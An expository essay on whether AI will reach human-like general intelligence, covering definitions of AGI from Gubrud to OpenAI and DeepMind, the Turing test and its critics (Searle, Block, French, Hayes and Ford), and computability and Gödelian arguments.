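# Whether AI Will Reach Human-Like General Intelligence: Definitions, Tests and Forecasts

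## What human-like general intelligence means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does only one task or a few, such as filtering spam or planning routes. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. The science journalist George Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that machines had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

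This dispute is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same term for different standards. They disagree about which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, and whether it has to work the way people do or only perform as well.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

AI itself is defined more loosely, without reference to people. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (third edition, 1992), Patrick Winston defined the field as the study of the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason and act. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, describes an AI system as having sensors that take in its surroundings, a reasoning module that decides what to do about them, and actuators that carry out the decision.

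The group's example is a machine that cleans a floor when the floor is dirty. A camera photographs the floor and produces a string of 0s and 1s. The reasoning module has to use this string to classify the floor as dirty or clean, then pick the action that serves the goal, either running the vacuum or staying still. The actuator is the vacuum cleaner, or strictly the signal that switches it on. Running the vacuum changes the floor, which changes the next photograph.

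It is hard to write a rule for what dirt looks like, so engineers usually use machine learning instead. They give a neural network (a web of small processing units joined by weighted connections) many pictures of floors, each labelled with the right answer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers are as close as possible to the right ones. The engineers then test the network on pictures it has never seen, and some errors always remain.

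A language model, the kind of system at the centre of the current debate, also fits this scheme. It is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually then to follow instructions and use tools. Its sensor may be a keyboard or a website, and its actuator may be software that submits a form.

None of this sets a level that a machine has to reach. The expert group said it did not base its definition on human intelligence because intelligence is a vague concept in both machines and people. It said researchers therefore mostly work with rationality, which means choosing the best action for a given goal with the resources available. Rationality is one of several aims that researchers have had. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook the expert group drew on, sort definitions of AI into four kinds, by whether they concern thought or behaviour and whether they compare the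 machine with a person or with an ideal of rationality. Here is what each of the four aims would require of the floor cleaner.

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | It concludes that the floor is dirty by the same mental steps as a person | It derives the decision by valid inference: dirty floors need cleaning, this floor is dirty, so clean it |
| **Acting** | An observer cannot tell its cleaning from a human cleaner's | It takes whichever action promises the best result for its goal, given its pictures and its battery |

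A working robot floor cleaner belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. If its makers wrote explicit rules, it also partly fits the cell above. It fits that cell much less well if a trained network makes the judgement, because the network has no list of premises that anyone could check. It fits the human side badly, since it may run at three in the morning in exact parallel lines, which no hired cleaner does. A person looking at the same floor might notice the crumbs, remember that guests are coming at six, and leave the job until five.

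To show that a program thinks as people do, a researcher needs evidence about how people think, from introspection, psychological experiments or brain scans. In 1961, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the reasoning steps of their General Problem Solver with those of human subjects working on the same problems, rather than checking only whether its solutions were correct. Other early authors were less careful and took a program's good performance as proof that it was a good model of human performance. According to the article *Computational Intelligence*, early researchers seldom separated the engineering view from the psychological one, but the engineering view later came to dominate AI and the psychological view much of cognitive science.

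In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth judge an agent, meaning anything that acts in an environment, "solely by how it acts". They suggest that nobody can therefore fake intelligence. An artificial tsunami made by exploding a bomb in the ocean is still a real tsunami, and artificial intelligence would likewise be real intelligence that people had made. This engineering view uses the behavioural criterion, which holds that what a system does is enough to decide whether it is intelligent. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, rests on the same criterion. People who hold the process criterion think that how a system produces its behaviour matters too.

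Poole and Mackworth leave open whether every intelligent agent is computational, that is, whether its decisions can always be broken down into simple operations that a physical device could carry out. The founders of the field were bolder. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to work on a conjecture about learning and all the other features of intelligence. It held that people could, in principle, describe each of them precisely enough to build a machine that simulates it. They thought the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was their own inability to write the programs.

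The Dartmouth conjecture claims that someone could describe intelligence precisely and that a machine needs only such a description. Machine learning has since offered a way to build capable machines without one. The European expert group recommends it for problems that nobody can specify precisely, such as understanding speech or interpreting a picture. For example, a floor cleaner trained on labelled pictures can tell dirty floors from clean ones although nobody has described dirt to it. Its weights precisely describe the network, but not the person who labelled the pictures. So a machine may come to do what people do even if nobody has written the description that the Dartmouth proposers had in mind. Such a machine can be useful, but its success is less help in finding out whether it judges floors as people do.

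### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that fully automated arms production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. He used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

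Gubrud's test for an AGI was whether it could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, or planning a battle. It could be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and it needed neither consciousness nor any other competence irrelevant to its job. He thought that real systems would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote,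 dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

Goertzel wanted to avoid "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used in nearly the same sense. That term implied that existing systems were weak, which was an odd description of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It also had a separate meaning in philosophy, the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and that "intelligence" has no settled meaning. Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions of it.

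The book's definition, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve ones that were unknown when the system was built. Gubrud had also required systems to acquire knowledge, but not to understand themselves, and he measured them by the jobs they could take over. The two senses have since diverged further.

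### The definitions now in use

Of the present definitions, OpenAI's is closer to Gubrud's. In its charter, which the programmer Simon Willison dates to April 2018, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) splits this into breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action.

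The definition has the advantage of referring to something observable outside the laboratory, but it leaves a lot undecided. "Most" work might mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a machine that outperforms the average bookkeeper may not outperform the best one. The definition also seems to exclude unpaid work, such as raising one's own children.

Defining AGI became a practical problem once money depended on it. Willison pointed out how hard it was for OpenAI to sign an agreement with Microsoft, its main investor at the time, that required knowing when AGI had arrived. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, which relays a TechCrunch account of reporting by The Information, a 2023 contract between the two companies tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. This account is third-hand and deserves some caution. If it is right, the companies chose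 a test that accountants could apply and that a narrow but lucrative product could pass.

OpenAI has since come to rely less on the term. The same newsletter reports that, under an amended agreement of April 2026, AGI no longer releases the company from its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles chief executive Sam Altman published that spring shifted attention from a future AGI towards more immediate questions. When Astra came out in September, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman still closed the briefing by welcoming his listeners to "the AGI era". Days earlier, according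 to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from cognition rather than paid work. Their reference point is a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, which they divide into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They compare the system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of these adults on each one, while a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably leave it unable to do some things that most people can. The faculties come from human psychology, but the researchers judge a system by what it accomplishes and take no position on how it does so.

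A machine could satisfy one of these definitions and fail the other. Suppose a system does most paid office work better than the staff, but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game in an afternoon or work out who in a conversation has taken offence. It might meet OpenAI's definition, depending on how the work is counted, but not DeepMind's. A system with the faculties of a median adult and no particular professional skill would meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's, because it would outperform hardly anyone at their own job. Other researchers score machines on the abilities that intelligence tests measure in people, or define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, without reference to people.

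Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, objects to the word "general". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and seems general to people only because the problems they can think of are the ones their minds are suited to. Goertzel agrees that no real intelligence is totally general, but holds that some systems are more general than others. LeCun's objection applies more to the name than to the goal, because a machine could still match people across the tasks that people do, even if those are a small fraction of all possible tasks.

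Generality also differs from level of ability, though public argument often confuses the two. Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That claim sounds absurd to anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that surpasses people at everything, as Agüera y Arcas says many now do. Joscha Bach, another early proponent of AGI, objects instead that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. His standard includes how a system acquired its abilities, a criterion that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has written into a definition.

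### Human-level and human-like

A machine can perform as well as people without working the way they do. A calculator is far above human level at long multiplication, but nobody would call it human-like. People work in decimal digits, carry in their heads, slow down as the numbers grow, and sometimes make mistakes, such as writing 54 for seven times eight. The calculator uses electronic circuits to multiply in binary, and its performance doesn't decline with repeated use. Making it human-like would require adding delays and errors, which would make it a worse calculator.

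Chess is a less obvious case, because a list of moves shows little about how the players chose them. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, partly by searching millions of positions a second, whereas a grandmaster examines a handful of promising lines and recognises much of the rest from experience. A program could also be human-like without being strong, for example by reproducing a beginner's typical blunders.

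"Human-level" means performing as well as people do, by whatever internal process. "Human-like" means resembling people in how they do a task, including the errors they make. Gubrud, OpenAI and DeepMind all define something human-level. "Human-like general intelligence" also requires a machine to do tasks the way people do, and evidence that it has reached the human level may not show that.

### The paradox

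The Dartmouth proposal was to simulate human intelligence, and many later definitions also used people as the standard. Human thought is an awkward standard for three reasons.

1. **People do not fully know the standard.** Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that many debates in human cognitive science remain unsettled, and they offer their ten faculties as a practical framework, without claiming a definitive account of cognition. A claim that a machine thinks like a person compares it with something that nobody has completely described.

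2. **Identical behaviour may come from different processes.** A calculator and a careful clerk return the same product, and the product does not reveal which of them worked it out. Likeness in what a machine does therefore leaves open whether it is like a person in how it does it.

3. **A machine that surpasses people stops resembling them.** Gubrud thought that merely to reproduce human intelligence in a machine was probably to surpass it, since the machine would not tire, would have direct access to databases, and would not need twenty years of education for each new copy. He expected AI to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". Goertzel, in Musser's article, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". A machine may overtake people at some abilities while it still trails them at others, so there may be no moment at which it is like them, and each further gain in speed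 or accuracy takes it further from the person who writes 54.

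## Does successful imitation show intelligence?

Turing's imitation game is the best-known test that judges intelligence by behaviour. Most of the philosophical dispute is about what a machine's success in the game would prove.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaced it with a question about a game. He wrote that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the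 woman's part to a man, and most people since have understood the machine's task as simply passing for human.

Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest but allows questions on almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

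He explains most clearly why he takes the result seriously when he compares the game to an oral examination. The premises and conclusion of his argument are roughly as follows.

1. Examiners question candidates to find out whether they understand a subject or have "learnt it parrot fashion".
2. The examiners have only the answers to go by.
3. A machine could in principle give answers that were just as satisfactory, for as long as the questions lasted.
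4. So anyone who credits the candidate with understanding should credit the machine too.

Turing imagines a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". An interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that this wouldn't scan.

The best reply is that examiners rely on more than the answers. They also know that the candidate is a person, and that people cannot memorise a response to everything an examiner might ask. They don't know that a machine has the same limit.

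Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and so fail the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, but added that it need not worry anyone if a machine did play well. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Whether such a machine would also be conscious is a separate question, and the arguments that follow concern only intelligence and understanding.

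Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds an earlier form of the game in the closing paragraphs of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote in 1948. In this version, the players communicate only in chess moves. A rather poor player sits in one room, and his opponent in the other is either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand. Turing said the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which he was facing, and that he had tried a less tidy version himself.

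Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, ask why the human opponent had to be a poor player. They point out that weak players rely more on searching through possible moves, and strong players more on recognising familiar positions, so the restriction makes the person play more like the machine. Turing may simply have wanted an even match. Still, their point applies to any imitation test. An interrogator may fail to tell a person from a machine because the task leaves the person little room to do anything a machine would not.

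### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made the most famous attack on the test in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued:

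1. The man follows a program, and his answers pass the test.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program would do nothing that he does not do.
4. So a machine can pass the test by running a program without understanding anything.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of what produces the answers. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro supports this reply in *The Mimicry Trap*, a 2026 preprint, by noting that Broca's area processes sentence structure without grasping what the sentences mean, and that no other brain region understands language by itself either. People still understand language, so a system can understand something that none of its parts understands.

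Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the questions are about. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would then be running two systems, his own mind and a second one whose knowledge is not available to him.

The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove the room's, but it does not establish that the room understands Chinese. Gilestro himself says that understanding emerges from "appropriately organised information processing", and deciding which organisation is appropriate requires considering how the room produces its answers. Anyone who defends the room this way is therefore no longer judging it by its answers alone.

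### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made his case with a machine that works so simply that hardly anyone would call it intelligent. He began by improving the test, because human judges are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of his father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and used a stricter criterion, the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

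He then imagined programmers who write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each further remark. Block's argument is short:

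1. This machine can respond sensibly to anything that anyone says to it within the hour.
2. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply.
3. So a capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its responses.

The obvious objection to Block's lookup machine is that nobody could build it. By Block's own figures, if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine would need about 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Gilestro concludes that any machine that people could build and that passed a rigorous test would have to be doing something more interesting than lookup. He makes a similar point about Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that takes up about 140 gigabytes and is 30 to 100 times smaller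 than its training text. It cannot contain a full copy of that text, although its size doesn't show how many passages it has memorised.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the behavioural criterion is a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable exception refutes such a claim. This will probably not persuade readers who care only about machines that somebody might build. His other answer is harder to reject. Newell and Simon, who built the General Problem Solver, held that the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing out of control. One could therefore amend the criterion to require sensible responses without an explosion of search. This amendment is meant to exclude the lookup table, but it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it concedes that process matters.

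Gilestro concedes the same point in his reply. His reason for trusting a machine that passes the test is that its limited size rules out one way of passing. On that view, good conversation is evidence of a certain kind of process, and the strength of the evidence depends on what other ways of producing the same conversation would take fewer resources.

Block also gives an example that doesn't require an impossible machine. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, copying the first grandmaster's moves against the second and the second's replies against the first. Both games are brilliant, but anyone who learns how he does it will stop thinking he is a genius, even though his moves haven't changed.

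Some philosophers still defend judging by output alone. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that how a system passes is irrelevant to the verdict, because the judge sees only what it writes. He compares this to a television cooking contest, where the judge goes by the taste of the dish. This seems right as a description of how people reach verdicts. But Rapaport allows that language models may not be intelligent, and holds that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people think a system has it. Anyone who wants to know whether the verdict is correct still has to address Jones's argument.

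Block insists only that at least one kind of processing, such as lookup, cannot produce intelligent behaviour. He imagines Martians who trade with people, make films that people enjoy and contribute to human journals, but whose minds work quite differently from human ones. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument therefore supports a process criterion for intelligence, but not a requirement that intelligent machines work as people do.

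### Questions that depend on a human life

Searle and Block thought the Turing test was too easy to pass. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that it was too hard, at least for anything that had not lived as a human.

1. People have many associations below the level of conscious thought, which they acquire by living in human bodies and human societies.
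2. An interrogator can bring these out with the right questions, for example by asking how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or for air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water.
3. A machine that has not lived such a life will lack the associations, and its ratings will differ from those that a sample of people gave beforehand.
4. So the interrogator will expose it, however intelligent it is.

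French concluded that the game tests for human intelligence in particular and is a poor guide to intelligence in general.

This is a reason to discount failures but not passes. If French is right about how searching such questions are, a pass should be more impressive. Turing had already accepted that a thinking machine might fail, and his average interrogator, with only five minutes for questions, would have been very unlikely to poll a sample of the public first.

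The claim that only a human life could supply the associations now looks doubtful. Language models learn from text by people who have lived human lives, and that text may carry many of the associations. "Flugblogs" resembles other words that appear near words for heavy or clumsy things far more often than near words for breakfast. A machine with a body, as in Stevan Harnad's robotic version of the test, might acquire still more associations. Researchers can test whether a given model's ratings match people's. A match would show that the model had picked up the associations, but not that it had acquired them as people do.

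### Imitation as a goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the field should abandon the test. They objected that it is a badly designed experiment, because a machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, and a cleverer judge might have found one.

Hayes and Ford also objected that, to win the game, engineers would have to build "an artificial con artist". Their evidence came from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s. One winning program was programmed to mistype a word occasionally, then backspace and correct it at human typing speed. Some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

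Their argument about what engineers should build instead rests on a comparison with flight.

1. While inventors tried to imitate birds, with flapping wings and even beaks, they made little progress.
2. They succeeded once they treated lift, stability and control as separate problems and solved them by any means that worked.
3. Human intelligence stands to AI as birds stood to flight.
4. So AI researchers should look for general principles of cognition, and build machines that extend people's abilities without copying people.

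The complaint about judges is sound, so a pass is only as good as the questioning that led to it. Hayes and Ford go too far when they add that the game can register only complete success. Turing stated his forecast as a percentage, and anyone who runs the game can count how often the judges are wrong. The comparison with flight may well be good advice to engineers, but it does not address what a pass would show, since a machine that nobody could tell from a gull in the air would certainly be flying.

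The historian of computing Bernardo Gonçalves thinks such critics of the Turing test have mistaken a thought experiment for a laboratory protocol. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) blames most of six common criticisms on Weizenbaum, who in 1966 described his ELIZA experiment as a striking form of Turing's test.

| Criticism | Gonçalves's answer | What the answer rests on |
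|---|---|---|
| The test encourages people to build deceptive machines | Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse, and excluded one engineered to pass | Turing's writings of 1950 and 1951 |
| Turing overestimated people, who are easy to fool | He described how easily people imagine intelligence in 1948, and thought experts were biased the other way | The 1948 report |
| It is a poor benchmark | He used the game to illustrate what digital computers could do, and practical contests came decades later | The structure of the 1950 paper and the history of the contests |
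| The 1950 paper is unserious or contradicts itself | The irony is deliberate, and the different versions of the game answer particular critics | Turing's disputes with those critics in 1949 |
| Imitation is a harmful goal | Machines displaced workers long before Turing, and the fault lies in how societies share the gains | Economic history |
| A pass teaches nothing about AI | Learning systems improve markedly beyond certain scales, and can master language from patterns of use | The record of language models |

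The top four answers depend on reading Turing historically, as Gonçalves says. The other two could be correct even if Gonçalves had misread Turing completely. A reader could accept his entire historical argument and still doubt that passing a present-day contest shows intelligence, because Turing's intentions do not determine what such contests measure.

The answer about deception is also weaker than it looks. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 broadcast in which Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into an intended form. But in 1950 Turing had written that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator, which sounds like designing a machine to pass.

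If Gonçalves is right that such machines do not qualify, someone has to find out how the engineers made a machine before its result can count, and typed messages will not reveal that. His defence of the test therefore brings back a condition on process. This condition is hard to apply to language models, because predicting what people write is a different aim from deceiving an interrogator but produces much of the same skill.

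### The AI effect and the mimicry trap

Gonçalves suspects that people who say we learn nothing from a pass are partly showing the AI effect, the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it didn't. The computer scientist Larry Tesler reportedly said that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

The pattern is much older than computers. Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's calculator astonished European academics because few people could do arithmetic. As late as the Second World War, people still took fast mental calculation as a sign of intellectual talent. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue won in 1997, and so did Go after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

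In a 1948 passage that Gonçalves quotes, Turing says that one man may consider an object intelligent and another not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". In 1950 he added that critics shown how a machine did something would think the method, whatever it was, "really rather base".

Gilestro goes further and accuses critics of a "mimicry trap", in which they define genuine intelligence so that certain beings cannot qualify, whatever they do. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Printers had refused it because they did not believe she could have written it, and by his account eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and vouched for her authorship. Thomas Jefferson still called the poems published under her name "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro says the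 moral stakes are not comparable with those of doubting a computer, but he claims the error in reasoning is the same.

He does not accuse everyone who doubts machine intelligence. To call a pass evidence but not proof is, he says, reasonable. The trap is to treat it as no evidence at all. He offers a checklist for spotting it, which includes these questions:

- What evidence would change the critic's mind?
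- Would the critic apply the same standard to people?
- Did the criterion change after a machine met it?
- Does the critic count a machine's training as contamination, but a person's schooling as education?

Block's objection is reasonable. He explains why lookup is not intelligence, applies the same standard to Jones, and would withdraw the objection for a machine that worked differently. No performance by a program would ever persuade Searle, which can make his position look weaker, but he gave an argument for it, and that argument can be sound even if no behaviour could refute it. His opponents have to find a false step in the argument, as the systems reply tries to do.

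Gilestro also says that the objection that the answers may have been in a model's training data is unfalsifiable, but his own paper has a counterexample. He reports that Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a mathematical research system on 700 open conjectures of Paul Erdős and obtained seemingly new solutions to five. They investigated whether the system had retrieved these solutions by checking its recorded reasoning, although they could not be certain.

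The charge has more force against critics whose definition of intelligence already settles the question. Gilestro's example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. On Gilestro's reading, Floridi defines intelligence as the processing of meanings and classifies language models as processing only the form of texts. If that reading is fair, it follows that the models are not intelligent, without anyone having to examine one.

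### Moving a criterion and correcting it

The best-known objections to Turing's test were published long before language models began to pass versions of it. Searle's appeared in 1980, Block's in 1981, French's in 1990, and Hayes and Ford's in 1995. Gilestro's view that critics abandoned the test when models began to pass therefore does not fit these critics, though it might fit people who endorsed the test until a machine passed it.

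People can have honest reasons for rejecting a test of intelligence even after a machine passes it. Many people once thought a machine would need broad intelligence to play excellent chess, but Deep Blue did so and could do almost nothing else. Those who then dropped chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that playing it well does not require such intelligence. ELIZA provided similar evidence about brief, friendly conversation. In both cases, critics can point to a system that succeeds at the task but plainly lacks the ability people thought it required.

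Critics who revise a test of intelligence after a machine passes it may be correcting the test or only avoiding the conclusion that the machine is intelligent. A correction has a reason that doesn't depend on how that machine is judged, such as another system that passes the test but clearly isn't intelligent. It also applies to people and leaves a new test that a machine could pass. Critics who are only avoiding the conclusion have no such example, and their only reason for calling the test too easy is that this machine passed it.

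Turing himself changed his choice of test in response to criticism. According to Gonçalves, he was content to use chess as a test until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi challenged him. Critics dismissed chess as bound by rules and demanded mastery of language. Turing switched to conversation before any machine had played chess well.

By the same standard, extending the test from five minutes to an hour, or replacing average judges with trained ones, is a correction, since ELIZA fooled people in short exchanges. Demanding ever longer tests, with no example of an unintelligent machine that passes the current one, looks more like evasion. A critic who says a language model passes a professional exam, such as the bar, from memory may be right, but without trying the model on new questions, the critic has changed the criterion without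 finding out whether it needed correcting.

### How to test a process criterion

A teacher who finds out that a student guessed the right answer will not give credit for understanding. Gilestro admits that this is a serious objection to judging by results, but he asks how anyone knows what the right process is. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness because it resembles past cases and be unable to explain the diagnosis any further, yet nobody dismisses this as mere statistics.

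A critic has to name a specific process that would disqualify a machine from counting as intelligent. "It is only statistics" is too broad, because a sufficiently general account of neurons might fit the same description. "It retrieves stored answers" is specific enough that it could be shown to be false.

The critic also has to say what observable difference the process would make. An hour's conversation could never expose Block's table, which by design has a reply to everything, so someone would have to open the machine. Real machines are easier to test because their storage is limited. If a researcher changes the names, numbers and setting of a familiar problem, a model that only retrieves stored answers should do much worse, while one that has learned the method should do almost as well. Researchers can also look inside a model, as they did with a network trained on moves in the board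 game Othello, and found that its internal activity tracked the position on the board.

People should take the same tests as machines, because people memorise too. A drop in a machine's score on altered problems means little without knowing how far people's scores drop on the same problems. A claim that a machine is human-like needs a stricter comparison that includes errors as well as scores. Block's Martians might fail that comparison without being any less intelligent.

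Finally, the critic should settle all this before seeing the results, since almost any method can seem unintelligent once someone has explained it. For example, someone who claims that a model passes the bar exam from memory could predict how much more its score will fall on newly written questions than law graduates' scores will, and agree to drop the claim if the difference is smaller than predicted.

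## Arguments about whether machines can reach human level

Some people have tried to settle whether machines can match human intelligence without testing any machine. The boldest claim that no computer could ever do it. Other critics accept that a suitable program exists, but deny that anyone could find it in a realistic time, or that language models are the right approach.

### The computability argument

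A task is computable if a finite list of unambiguous instructions, called an algorithm, can complete it. Long multiplication is computable, but some tasks are not, such as the halting problem, which is to work out for every possible program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof that no single program can do this goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) treats AI as the study of whether cognition is computable. He reasons that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. People have offered such arguments, but none is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is not computable. He concludes that there is "currently no known logical or mathematical reason" to think AI won't succeed.

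This conclusion does not depend on any particular way of building AI. Rapaport describes teaching his son to drive. He made left turns without thinking, so he had to watch himself and put the steps into words: signal, slow down, turn, speed up. His son followed the steps until he no longer needed them. A neural network may be a better model of the practised skill, and a list of rules may be a better model of the lesson, but both are computations.

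Nobody has proved that cognition is uncomputable, but the lack of an accepted proof doesn't show that it is computable, and someone might still find one. Rapaport counts an aspect of cognition as computable when a program's inputs and outputs match a person's, so a program could meet this standard while using different steps.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known attempt to disprove that machines can reach human level in 1961. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) sets out his argument in an appendix and argues against it. Lucas started from Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic has a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". The system cannot prove the formula, but people can see that it is true. Lucas held that every machine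 is a formal system in physical form. He concluded that minds are not machines, because for any machine there would be a truth that a person can see but the machine cannot prove.

The weakness in Lucas's argument is that a mathematician can see that the formula is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including this formula. Nobody could easily check the consistency of a program as complicated as a human mind. A machine could also reason that if a given system is consistent, its formula is true, and Lucas's mathematician can do no better than that.

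*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a different impossibility claim, that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that engineers would have to model to produce AGI. The main theoretical objection it considers is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. Supporters of this objection appeal to two ideas:

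- **The universal approximation theorems.** A large enough neural network can match any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as anyone likes.
- **The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.** A universal computer can simulate every physical process. This is a claim about physics, and nobody has proved it as mathematicians prove theorems.

Even if nobody can model a brain exactly, that is far from showing that AGI is impossible. Forecasters cannot predict the weather in detail two months ahead, but their simulations still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an engineer who wants to build a machine that thinks well does not have to predict what any particular person will think next.

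### Cost and time

A computable task may still need more time or memory than any computer could have. A program could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but there are too many games for any computer to do so. Block's table of sensible conversations is also computable, but it would not fit in the universe. Rapaport sets such physical limits aside.

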